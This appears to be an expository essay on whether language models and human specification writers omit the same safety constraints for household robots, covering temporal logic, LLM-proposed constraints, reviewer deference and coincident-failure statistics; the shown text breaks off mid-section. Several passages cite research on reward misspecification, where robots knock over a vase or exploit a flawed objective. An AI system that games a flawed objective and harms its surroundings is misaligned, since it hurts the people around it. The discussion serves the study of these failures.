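# Do language models and human authors leave out the same constraints when they specify a task?

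## How constraints go missing from a task specification

A task specification is a written statement, in logic, code or plain language, of what a system must achieve and must not do. A constraint is a condition that the system's behaviour must satisfy whatever else it achieves. It is meant to prevent a hazard, which is a state or event that can lead to harm. People who write specifications leave constraints out. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) trace many failures of robots at everyday tasks to instructions that omit commonsense details. They add that writing out every detail by hand takes a long time and often still leaves gaps.

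One remedy is to ask a language model for the constraints that the author omitted. This helps only where the model's omissions differ from the author's, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people seldom write down what everybody knows. A constraint that neither the author nor the model proposes is a joint omission. If both omit constraints because people seldom write them down, asking the model gives less protection than it seems to.

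### A formula that permits harm

Suppose that a household robot must put a cup of tea on the table. An engineer can express the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of states that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "object A is at location X", the example in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025). Operators fix when those propositions have to hold. The operator F, for "finally" or "eventually", requires a proposition to become true at some moment. The operator G, for "globally" or "always", requires it to be true at every moment. The engineer writes:

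F(cup_on_table) AND G(NOT collision)

The cup must be on the table at some moment, and the robot must never collide with anything. Something always holds exactly when its opposite never happens, so G(p) is equivalent to NOT F(NOT p). Pnueli's logic describes infinite sequences, but a task such as bringing a cup of tea ends. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the safety of robot arms, therefore uses a version for finite sequences, in which "eventually" means before the run ends and "always" means throughout the run.

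Suppose that, in a run of four moments, the robot grips the cup, turns its wrist so that the hot tea pours over a dog asleep on the floor, crosses the room, and sets the empty cup on the table. The proposition cup_on_table is false at the first three moments and true at the fourth, which satisfies F, and collision is false at all four, which satisfies G. A program that checks the run against the formula reports success even though the robot scalded the dog.

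An engineer who had thought of this could add G(holding_cup → cup_upright), which requires the cup to be upright whenever the robot holds it. But the original formula contains no proposition about tilt or tea. The engineer left both out when choosing the vocabulary, before deciding how to use F or G. Some systems fix that vocabulary in advance. The prompt that *SENTINEL* (2025) uses for household robots limits the model to ten object states, including open, closed, dirty and plugged in. None of them describes whether a cup is full or how far it leans.

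Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe almost the same errand in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*. Their imagined robot carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. The intended safety requirement is to spill it on neither, but the rule someone actually encodes may leave out the dog. In another case, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can follow a path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher off the table. The task included a constraint against collisions, but it did not cover this harm because whoever defined "collision" had the arm in mind.

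These cases are hypothetical, but simulated robots behave similarly. Huang and colleagues monitored seven robot control models against ten reusable LTL rules, such as keeping a stable grasp until release and getting liquid into its intended container. Runs that reached their goal still broke rules. In food plating and serving tasks, successful runs averaged about 0.10 violations each time a rule applied, compared with about 0.06 across all runs. These simulated violations caused no real injuries, and the researchers already knew which rules to check. Still, the results show that reaching a goal is poor evidence of having reached it safely.

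Writing a longer formula would not solve the problem either, because a person or a system would still have to work out the constraints for each new environment. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a variant of LTL for reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, because a logical formula keeps its meaning from one environment to the next and a reward function may not. Even so, the constraints a task needs can change with the environment. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same instruction carries different safety requirements in different surroundings. Moving a liquid, for example, calls for more care near electronic devices.

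### Asking a language model for the missing constraints

First, a person gives the model a description of the task and usually of the scene. The model returns candidate constraints, such as keeping the cup upright and away from the laptop. A person accepts or rejects each candidate, and then the person or a model translates the accepted ones into logic. The request for unstated conditions can be a single line. In *RM-VLM* (2026), which turns task descriptions into reward machines (diagrams of the stages of a task and the reward for each), the prompt includes an instruction to add a necessary precondition even where the task description does not directly describe it.

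Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a working system around the first two steps. They wanted a robot arm to respect common-sense constraints, which they found tedious to specify by hand because they change with the object and the scene. Cameras supply a three-dimensional map with a label on each object. For every object on the map, the system sends the model a few worked examples, a short description of the scene, and the names of that object and the one the robot is holding. The model's answers specify which spatial relations to avoid, which objects to move cautiously near, and whether the gripper may rotate freely. For a cup of water in a scene with a laptop, the answers amount to "not above the laptop", "slowly near the laptop" and "do not rotate". No person approves these constraints before a safety filter applies them, altering the robot's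 commands as little as it can to keep the arm within the limits. The filter uses control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a moving system inside a safe region, whereas the tea example uses LTL.

Brunke and colleagues scored the proposals against a reference list of more than 50 constraints, counting any the model missed as omissions. When they asked GPT-4o for everything at once, it produced 78% of the listed constraints, and 29% of what it proposed was on the list. When they asked about one item at a time, the figures rose to 99% and 60%. The 99% does not predict performance in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the researchers adjusted the final prompt until its accuracy on their validation data satisfied them. Asking whether it is safe to hold this cup above that laptop also names the hazard, so answering is closer to recognising a constraint, or agreeing that it matters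 once someone has named it, than to proposing one unprompted. Because people wrote the list, a constraint that both they and the model missed would not lower the score.

Even with the better prompt, only 60% of the proposals were on the list, so the procedure needs someone to accept or reject them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives that job to an engineer. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding hazards in a design. For every command in the system, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. With the tea robot's command "release the cup", the robot might fail to release it when it should, release it where that does harm, release it too early or too late, or stop the movement halfway. Each of these then needs four types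 of causal scenario, so a small system with 20 commands can generate 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. The model drafts these, and the engineer dismisses the wrong ones and adds others. This is a model-first review, in which the model writes the list and a person then checks it.

Other systems divide the work differently. Wu and colleagues keep a stored library of safety rules, and when a plan looks unsafe, an inspecting model adds any rules it thinks are missing. A second automatic reviewer, working from a prompt, decides whether each addition enters the library. If both tend to overlook the same kind of rule, this check won't reveal the omission. *LogicGuard* (2025) instead leaves the safety constraints to human experts. Its model proposes only constraints that make the agent more efficient, so it won't supply a safety constraint that the experts forget.

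Researchers have carefully engineered the last step, translation into logic. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), experts found errors of meaning in 13 of 112 formulas that a model had produced from industrial requirements, and engineers corrected all 13 within ten minutes with the help of a diagram. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) translates a user's rules into formal properties and then back into plain language so that the user can confirm them. Both methods guard against errors in stated constraints, but they don't supply constraints that nobody stated. The prompt in *SENTINEL* even requires the number of formulas to match the number of safety requirements, which is sensible for translation but rules out any additions. Any missing constraints therefore have to be added earlier, either by the model when it proposes candidates or by the person who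 reviews them.

### Known and unsaid, or unknown

A human author can omit a constraint because they don't know about it, or because they know it but don't state it. Both omissions look the same in the specification. The engineer who wrote the tea formula surely knows that a tilted cup spills, but may not know that a shelf beside the table is loose.

When a model points out a missing constraint, an author who already knew it will probably agree at once and need only a moment's reading to fix the omission. An author who did not know it has to judge an unfamiliar claim, and may reject a true warning as far-fetched or accept a false one because it sounds careful. A model that only reminds people of what they already know could still be very useful, but it would not help with hazards they don't know about.

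An author may know a constraint and still leave it out. Requirements engineers, who find out what the future users of a system need, use the term tacit knowledge for what a person knows and acts on but does not say. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, write that knowledge stays tacit because people do not realise they have it or struggle to put it into words. Someone who has carried tea for forty years keeps the cup level without thinking about it and would struggle to say how much tilt is too much. Interviews are the usual way to draw out such knowledge. Breaux and Singhal also argue that needs that nobody says or writes down are rare in the data from which language models learn, so models will probably answer poorly about them. This is more a prediction about tacit knowledge than a measurement of it, because they infer it from the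 general finding that a model's accuracy on a question grows with the number of relevant documents in its training data.

Reporting bias, unlike tacit knowledge, is a property of text rather than of a person. Text tends to mention the unusual and leave out the ordinary, so how often something appears in text misstates how often it happens in the world. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) derives this bias from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim about how much a speaker should say, which implies that people do not usually state the obvious. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) adds that speakers share most of their knowledge of the world and talk efficiently, so they leave out the trivial and mention the extraordinary. Text can still convey a constraint by reporting violations of it. Hardly anyone writes that they carried their tea upright across the room, but people do write that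 they spilled it, because a spill is worth mentioning. Experiments must determine how far models inherit the bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) suggests that very large models overcome some forms of it.

### Four groups of constraints

The tea robot's constraints fall into four groups, according to how common the hazard is and whether anyone has written about it.

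| Group | Example for the tea robot | Where the knowledge lies |
|---|---|---|
| Often written | Keep off the hot stove | Manuals, safety advice, warnings to children |
| Known to all and seldom written | Keep the cup upright | Nearly every adult's habits |
| Rare but documented | Do not set a hot glass cup on cold stone | A few hospital injury records |
| Rare and unwritten | Put no weight on the loose shelf | One resident's memory |

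In the invented case of the glass cup, a hospital's records describe a few people who were burned or cut when a cup cracked on a cold stone surface. Most human authors would never have heard of this hazard, while a model trained on those records might have the information and might or might not mention it. The loose shelf is an unwritten hazard, one that no accessible text describes. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) notes that context an AI tool cannot reach cannot affect its results. A camera would help with the lamp cord that Tsai and colleagues describe, since the cord is in plain view, but a loose shelf may look like any other shelf.

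The group alone does not determine why a human author leaves a constraint out. A resident who leaves the shelf out of the specification knows about it but doesn't mention it, whereas an engineer at the robot's manufacturer doesn't know about it. Any author knows that the cup should be upright, so one who leaves that out almost certainly knew it and didn't say it.

Constraints can also move between groups. Brunke and colleagues use the upright cup of water as an example, and Huang and colleagues include keeping water in its cup among their safety rules. This obvious constraint now appears several times in robotics papers, and later models may learn from those papers. A model that proposes "keep the cup upright" may therefore be repeating a published example, which is weak evidence that it would propose an equally obvious constraint that no researcher has yet used as an example.

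Two authors who each miss many constraints will miss some of the same ones by chance, even if they learned from different sources, so the number of shared omissions should be compared with the number expected by chance. Counting also gives an omission that leads to a stained tablecloth the same weight as one that leads to a scalded child. We therefore need to know whether human authors and language models omit the same constraints more often than chance would predict, and whether the omissions they share are the ones that do the most harm.

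## Four views of where shared omissions come from

Four arguments bear on why a person and a language model might leave out the same constraint. They concern the text that models learn from, the different ways people and models go wrong, the order in which people and models do their work, and the limits of any written list. The researchers who make these arguments seldom address one another. Some write about hospitals, contracts or software, so applying their arguments to the tea robot often goes a step beyond what they claim.

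### Shared text

Breaux and Singhal predict that models will answer poorly about needs that nobody has voiced. Applied to constraints, their argument implies that models and human authors will tend to leave out the same ones. People writing on the web left unsaid the same kinds of things that an author now leaves out of a specification, and for the same reasons. If a model does worst where it has the fewest documents to learn from, it will do worst on the constraints that the author was most likely to omit.

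Breaux and Singhal write about answering questions. Their argument seems to apply to proposals too, because proposing a constraint unprompted is harder than answering a question that already names the subject. Breaux and Singhal also don't expect audio and video recordings to help much, since a need that nobody voices is missing from those as well as from web pages.

A constraint can stay unwritten even after someone has discovered it. Breaux and Singhal give the example of a programmer who connects an audio library and finds, while writing the code, that the library restricts how sound is sampled and encoded, which the original requirements did not mention. The programmer adjusts the code but may never add the constraint to the documents, so anyone who learns from those documents will miss it too. They add that models produce made-up facts more often on thinly documented subjects, and that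 people tend to trust text that is easy to read, whether or not it is true. A reviewer could therefore get a fluent list with made-up hazards in place of the ordinary ones.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a model can propose only constraints that some text describes. Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues come close to stating this premise in a chapter of *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025). They write that language models rely on people's ability to put knowledge into words, and Michael Polanyi, who coined the term tacit knowledge, held that "we can know more than we can tell".

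However, a model can combine facts from different texts. It can learn from some that water runs out of a tilted cup and from others that water ruins electronics. If the scene contains a laptop, the model can then infer "do not carry the cup over the laptop" even if nobody ever wrote that sentence. The robot arm that Brunke and colleagues built depends on inferences of this kind. It is allowed to carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water, and one of their sample constraints forbids moving a candle below a balloon. Few safety manuals are likely to have a rule about candles and balloons, but plenty of text describes what flames do and what balloons are made of.

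There is also a mathematical argument that silence leaves traces in text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, imagine speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. "Three cups are on the table" entails "there are cups on the table", so a speaker who has said the longer sentence gains nothing by adding the shorter one. For speakers like these, Merrill and colleagues prove that a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when

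p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

where p is the probability of finding that sequence in text. The left side measures how readily speakers go on to y after saying x, compared with stopping there. The right side measures how readily they repeat y after having just said it. If the two are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly could thus recover a relation between sentences from the fact that people avoid spelling it out.

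The proof doesn't cover the inference the tea robot needs to make. "The cup is tilted" does not entail "tea spills", because spilling depends on physics and on how full the cup is, and the theorem deals only with what follows from the meaning of a sentence. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a test based on raw frequencies would need about ten billion sentences of text to handle four-word sentences, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about ten million times as much to handle ten-word ones. Real writers are also less economical than the proof assumes. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) points out that people repeat themselves to stress something important or to explain it. So the theorem refutes the claim that what people leave unsaid can never be recovered from text, but it doesn't show that today's models recover much of it.

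Models can also learn from records of what people do. According to *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model can find regularities in experts' recorded decisions and explain them to novices, which the experts could not do. Records of people carrying tea might show that they all keep the cup level. But somebody has to collect those records first, and few households keep any.

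Philosophers disagree about whether a model could hold such knowledge. Budding, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, roughly as internal states that carry a describable meaning and systematically shape the relevant outputs. Davies denied that neural networks could have it. If Budding is right, a model might have learned that cups should stay upright and still omit this when asked for constraints, much as the engineer does.

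*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a narrower argument by Collins and Thorne that these replies do not address. Scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly by using knowledge that forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and language models currently have no access to those conversations. A family is also a small, closed group, and everyone in it may know not to leave hot tea on the arm of the grandfather's chair because his hand shakes. A model could not infer that constraint from general physics, however much it knew.

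On the shared-text view, a person and a model will both propose the constraints that people often write down, such as keeping off the hot stove. Both will tend to omit constraints that everybody knows but hardly anybody writes down, such as keeping the cup upright, and these should make up most of their joint omissions. A few hospital records provide little training data on the hazard of putting a hot glass cup on cold stone, so the model and the person may well both miss it. The model has no source of information about the loose shelf, and the resident may not think to mention it. If models can infer constraints that nobody wrote down, the prediction about the upright cup fails, and the only joint omissions left are constraints that are rare or specific to one place.

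### Different failures

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that a second reasoner reduces error only to the extent that it fails differently from the first. If the engineer omits three of the ten constraints the tea robot needs, a model that omits the same three adds nothing, while a model that omits three others completes the list, even though each model alone would supply seven of the ten. The paper's argument applies to hospitals that have begun to use language models as a second opinion, often on the assumption that an extra check can only reduce error.

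Amoei and colleagues expect some difference because clinicians and models fail for very different reasons. Clinicians get tired, burn out and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Models make up content, change their answers when the same facts arrive in a different order, accept unsafe premises in a question and contradict themselves from one run to the next. An engineer may forget the dog at the end of a long day, but a model doesn't get tired, so its omissions probably have other causes.

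People and models also differ in what they can draw on. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), an analysis of how safety engineers work with AI, divides the engineers' competence into five parts: knowledge of the technical domain, command of safety standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the setting, and judgement about risk. Few engineers are strong in all five, so good teams combine people with different strengths. Siddique rates language models highly for work that depends on standards and documents, but doubts that more documents would give them experience, understanding of the setting or judgement, because people develop these by making predictions and seeing what happens.

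His example of how the setting matters is a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic where patients can't easily step aside, and critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia, who may not recognise a warning signal. Someone who knows the home can tell which of these applies, while a model may have been trained on more injury reports than any engineer could read. The hopeful conclusion is that each catches constraints the other leaves out.

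Amoei and colleagues don't go that far. They call the divergence "plausible rather than guaranteed" and describe three ways it can fail to occur. Most directly, a model trained on human writing may absorb the habits of thought that mislead people, which is the shared-text argument applied to medical reasoning. Some cases are also hard for everyone, and ambiguous symptoms can lead a clinician and a model to the wrong diagnosis for different reasons. The lamp cord caught on the pitcher may be a household equivalent, since it becomes dangerous only through a combination of ordinary things. Finally, the clinician or the model may adopt the other's answer after seeing it, which leaves in effect a single opinion.

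Amoei and colleagues also warn against inferring that errors overlap because they share a name. Both clinicians and models show anchoring, or sticking too closely to an early piece of information. But the clinician fixes on a first impression, while the model may be reacting to the order of the words in its prompt, so the two may go wrong on different patients. Since neither the causes of errors nor their labels show whether the errors coincide, Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to count the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model.

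The argument only partly applies to specifications, because a clinician making a diagnosis is judging a case already in front of them, whereas an omitted constraint never came up. Fatigue explains why an engineer forgets to mention the dog, but even a well-rested engineer can leave out that the cup must stay upright, probably because it seemed too obvious to write down. The case for different failures is therefore weakest for constraints that everybody knows. Someone who holds this view can answer that the model doesn't share the engineer's sense of what is too obvious to say, but according to the shared-text argument, it does.

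If failures do differ, the two authors should omit the same constraint no more often than chance would predict. Both would still propose the stove, and each would catch some of the everyday constraints that the other dropped. The model would add the glass cup on cold stone from the hospital records, and the resident would add the loose shelf. But an engineer at the manufacturer has never seen the shelf, so an engineer and a model would both omit it, however differently they fail.

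### The order of work

Siddique's main argument is that the same model can improve or degrade a safety analysis depending on who works first and who sees what. Many studies of AI in safety engineering assume that the model works first and a person reviews its output. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the hazards that an engineer fails to consider because of what the model showed them. He describes four mechanisms that produce it, using the example of a company that builds humanoid robots to care for elderly people at home.

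The model's list influences which hazards engineers think of. A model familiar with general robotics might organise the hazards around mechanical failure and collisions. Engineers who start from that list easily add another kind of collision, but they find it harder to think of what happens when a person with dementia misunderstands the robot, because no heading suggests it. The list may leave out an entire kind of hazard even if every entry is technically sound.

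Checking listed hazards also takes attention away from searching for unlisted ones. An engineer with one afternoon and a list of thirty hazards will tend to spend most of the afternoon on the list, because they can show progress with each item they verify and will know when they have finished. Searching for other hazards has no natural end and may turn up nothing.

On this account, engineers come to doubt the hazards they thought of that are missing from the model's list. When a hazard is on the list, the agreement feels like confirmation. When it isn't, the engineer has to trust their own judgement over a system trained on far more safety analyses than any one person has seen. Some will decide that the hazard can't matter much and drop it, even if they were right to identify it.

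Managers also shorten the engineers' schedule once they have watched a model produce a draft in minutes. With less time, the engineers rely more on the list and search less, and they need more confidence to insist on a hazard that the model did not mention. A thorough analysis and a hurried one can look identical on paper, so managers can't see the loss in the finished document, and nothing stops them from cutting the next schedule further. Siddique's equations multiply the four effects, since each reduces what the others have left.

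Neither shared text nor different failures can explain the joint omissions that arise when a person defers to a model's list. Suppose that the resident, asked alone, would have mentioned the loose shelf. Given a tidy list about spills, heat and collisions, the same resident agrees with every line and signs it without adding the shelf. The model could never have supplied the shelf, so both now omit it, even though they had quite different knowledge at the start. Amoei and colleagues fear a similar effect in hospitals, where clinicians' judgments become less independent as they defer to the model.

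A list might also have the opposite effect. An entry about hot liquids could remind the reviewer of the dog, and people generally recognise a hazard more easily than they think of one. Siddique's argument does not rule this out. He objects to engineers seeing the model's list before they have done their own analysis, but allows that the model can add useful findings afterwards. He draws his mechanisms from general research on how people use automated advice, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how large their effects are in safety engineering. He also allows that a person and a model may share blind spots even when they work separately, so the order of work may not explain every joint omission.

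If he is right, the reviewer will keep the stove and any everyday constraint that the model lists, but will be more likely to miss an unlisted everyday constraint than if they had worked without the model. The final specification will include the glass cup on cold stone if the model proposed it. The risk of omission rises most for the loose shelf, because only the person could have supplied it. Unlike the arguments about text and about causes of failure, this one implies that the number of joint omissions should change when the same person and model work in a different order.

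### The limits of any list

A good deal of research on AI safety assumes that no author can list every hazard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because going around would be slower. If the designers had worried about the vase, they could have penalized breaking it. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and "it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption."

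Amodei and colleagues argue that a designer who rewards a robot only for moving a box implicitly gives everything else in the room no value. A system that maximises its reward will then do any amount of damage elsewhere for a slight gain on the task. The damage will usually matter, because the room already reflects what people want and a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. The designer meant something closer to "move the box, subject to common-sense constraints". Amodei and colleagues link this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything in the world.

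*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an omission caused by a gap in the designer's vocabulary. Alice builds a robot to drive to a target and expects it to encounter grass and dirt. She trains it to tell these apart and rewards it for keeping to the dirt. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain detector produces a meaningless reading, and the robot may drive into it. Alice left lava out because she had no term for it, just as the tea engineer had no proposition about tilt, and not because she had decided it was acceptable. The paper also mentions King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his family. It concludes that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind, and not as a complete definition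 of it.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why the gaps are permanent by comparing rewards to contracts. Economists and lawyers gave up long ago on complete contracts, which would settle what each party must do in every possible situation. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. People fail to foresee some situations, decide that working out terms for others isn't worth the effort, and can't precisely describe or later verify still others. They also sometimes leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. For the same reasons, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

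A language model can help with only some of these causes. It makes situations easier to foresee, so it should leave fewer constraints that nobody thought of or thought worth writing down. But it can't help a robot detect a loose shelf if the robot's sensors don't register looseness. A constraint that the robot can't check won't protect anyone, even if the author and the model both propose it.

Listed constraints can be incomplete as well. The rule "never knock over the vase" fails if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, because most people would then sacrifice the vase. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods. A person hired to carry the boxes can handle all these cases. The worker walks around a vase even though the contract never mentions one, because law, custom and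 the prospect of blame supply the missing term. The worker fills the gap when the vase appears, so nobody has to anticipate it.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument about contracts to language models. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) observes that simulating the cost of a plan's constraints cannot reveal real hazards that the constraints leave out, so a specification can pass every test its writers devise and still miss a hazard. For people who reason this way, how far a person's list and a model's list overlap is a secondary question, because the combined list is still finite and still leaves out hazards. They think effort should go into safeguards that don't depend on the list, such as penalties for disturbing the surroundings or robots that act more cautiously in unfamiliar conditions.

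How dangerous the remaining gap is depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. A slow robot carrying lukewarm tea can do little harm, whatever its engineer forgot. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that human preferences are too complex to write down, but they describe most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective as harmless and say that designers can typically correct the objective. They expect catastrophe when a highly capable system pursues a fixed goal in a complex environment. A list-free safeguard also requires some specification, since someone has to define what counts as a disturbance. For an ordinary household robot, then, a longer list with fewer gaps may be quite useful, even though it will never be complete.

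This view is compatible with almost any result on the stove, the upright cup and the glass on cold stone, because a better author or model can always add such constraints to the list. Its only firm prediction is that some hazards will remain unwritten after every improvement, and that these will differ from home to home.

### Where the views disagree

The four views give different answers to four questions.

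1. Do models lack the obvious constraints, or do they fail to mention them? The shared-text argument requires that a model can neither recall nor infer that a cup should stay upright. If the model readily agrees once someone raises the matter, the gap lies in what it proposes, and a better way of asking might close it.

2. Do human and model omissions coincide more often than chance would predict? They should if both come from the same silence in the written record, and they should not if people and models fail for unrelated reasons. A fair comparison needs people who haven't seen the model's list, because the mechanisms that Siddique describes could otherwise create the overlap.

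3. Are the constraints that both miss the rare and serious ones? Shared text would leave mostly everyday constraints off both lists, though an everyday omission can still scald a child. If people and models do fill each other's gaps, what remains should be unwritten hazards that the particular person doesn't know about, together with cases that are hard for anyone. The argument about the limits of lists also points to unwritten hazards, but it gives no reason to think that all of them are serious.

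4. Does reading the model's list make a person miss more? Siddique predicts that it does when the list comes first. Amoei and colleagues would expect harm to the extent that the person defers to the model. If neither happens, and the list mostly reminds people of things they know, then model-first review would be the cheapest way to use a model's breadth of recall.

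## How shared omission is defined and measured

Let u_H(c) be the chance that a human author omits constraint c, and u_M(c) the chance that the model omits it. Any one author either includes the constraint or doesn't, so u_H is defined over a population. If 30 out of 100 comparable engineers would leave "keep the cup upright" out of the same task, its u_H is 0.3. For the model, u_M is the share of runs with the same prompt in which it omits the constraint.

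If the engineer and the model work separately, the chance that both omit c is u_H(c) × u_M(c). This formula is no longer valid once one of them reads the other's list, because the reader's omissions may then depend on what the other omitted.

### The covariance formula

To find the average joint omission over all constraints, write h for the average of u_H and m for the average of u_M. Each constraint differs from those averages by some amount:

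u_H(c) = h + a(c) and u_M(c) = m + b(c)

Here a(c) is positive when the constraint is harder than average for the human, and b(c) is positive when it is harder than average for the model. Multiplying the two gives

u_H(c) × u_M(c) = hm + h·b(c) + m·a(c) + a(c)·b(c)

The deviations a and b each average to zero over the whole set of constraints, so the two middle terms disappear in the average. The average of a(c)·b(c) is the covariance of u_H and u_M. So:

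average joint omission = (average u_H)(average u_M) + covariance of u_H and u_M

The first term is the joint omission expected by chance. The covariance is positive when people and the model tend to omit the same constraints, and negative when each tends to supply what the other omits.

The formula comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Engineers had often assumed that these programs would fail independently, so two programs that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this holds only if every input is equally difficult.

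They illustrate the point with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26). That is more than the 25% expected from independent coins because both respond to the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

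Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population of programmers, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. The covariance then equals the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. An input that is hard under one method may be easy under the other, so the covariance can be negative, and the two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Two engineers resemble Eckhardt and Lee's pair, while an engineer and a language model are closer to Littlewood and Miller's.

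*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program. This is closer to specification, since a reviewer who misses a fault is much like an author who misses a constraint. The data came from an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 students looked for faults by reading the code and 36 by testing it. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each of two programs.

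In the first program, readers missed 41.2% of the faults on average and testers missed 47.2%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester would both miss 19.4% of the faults. Multiplying the two miss rates for each fault and averaging the products gives 19.9%, so the covariance was close to zero. In the second program, independence would give 21.7%, but the fault-by-fault calculation gives 17.9%, so each method partly made up for the other's misses. For example, testers missed one fault 94% of the time, but readers missed it only 15% of the time. The 17.9% is calculated from separate groups of readers and testers, not counted from real pairs.

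### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

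Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. For each case, they compared the 241 results from each program with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already run on several million tests.

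The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such cases if failures were independent. This excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two cases, eight programs failed.

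One of the shared faults was an omission. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which some students did by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, not to a flaw in the specification. Programs from the two universities also had faults in common, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

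About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that debugging removes individual slips and leaves the common misconceptions. The second suggestion matters for specifications that colleagues have reviewed, because reviewers will probably have caught a constraint that only one engineer would forget. The omissions that remain are more likely to be ones that most engineers make.

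The experiment used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

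Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that, despite correlated failures, groups of three voting programs from the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, however, were less reliable than some single programs. Whether extra versions help has become a practical question again, because language models have made programs easy to write and, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to generate many versions from one specification.

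### Three cases with the same omission rate

Suppose the tea robot needs 100 constraints, and the engineer and the model each omit 24 of them on average. Those averages don't determine how many constraints they both omit.

If the engineer's omissions are unrelated to the model's, the covariance is zero, and both omit the same 5.76% of the constraints (0.24 × 0.24).

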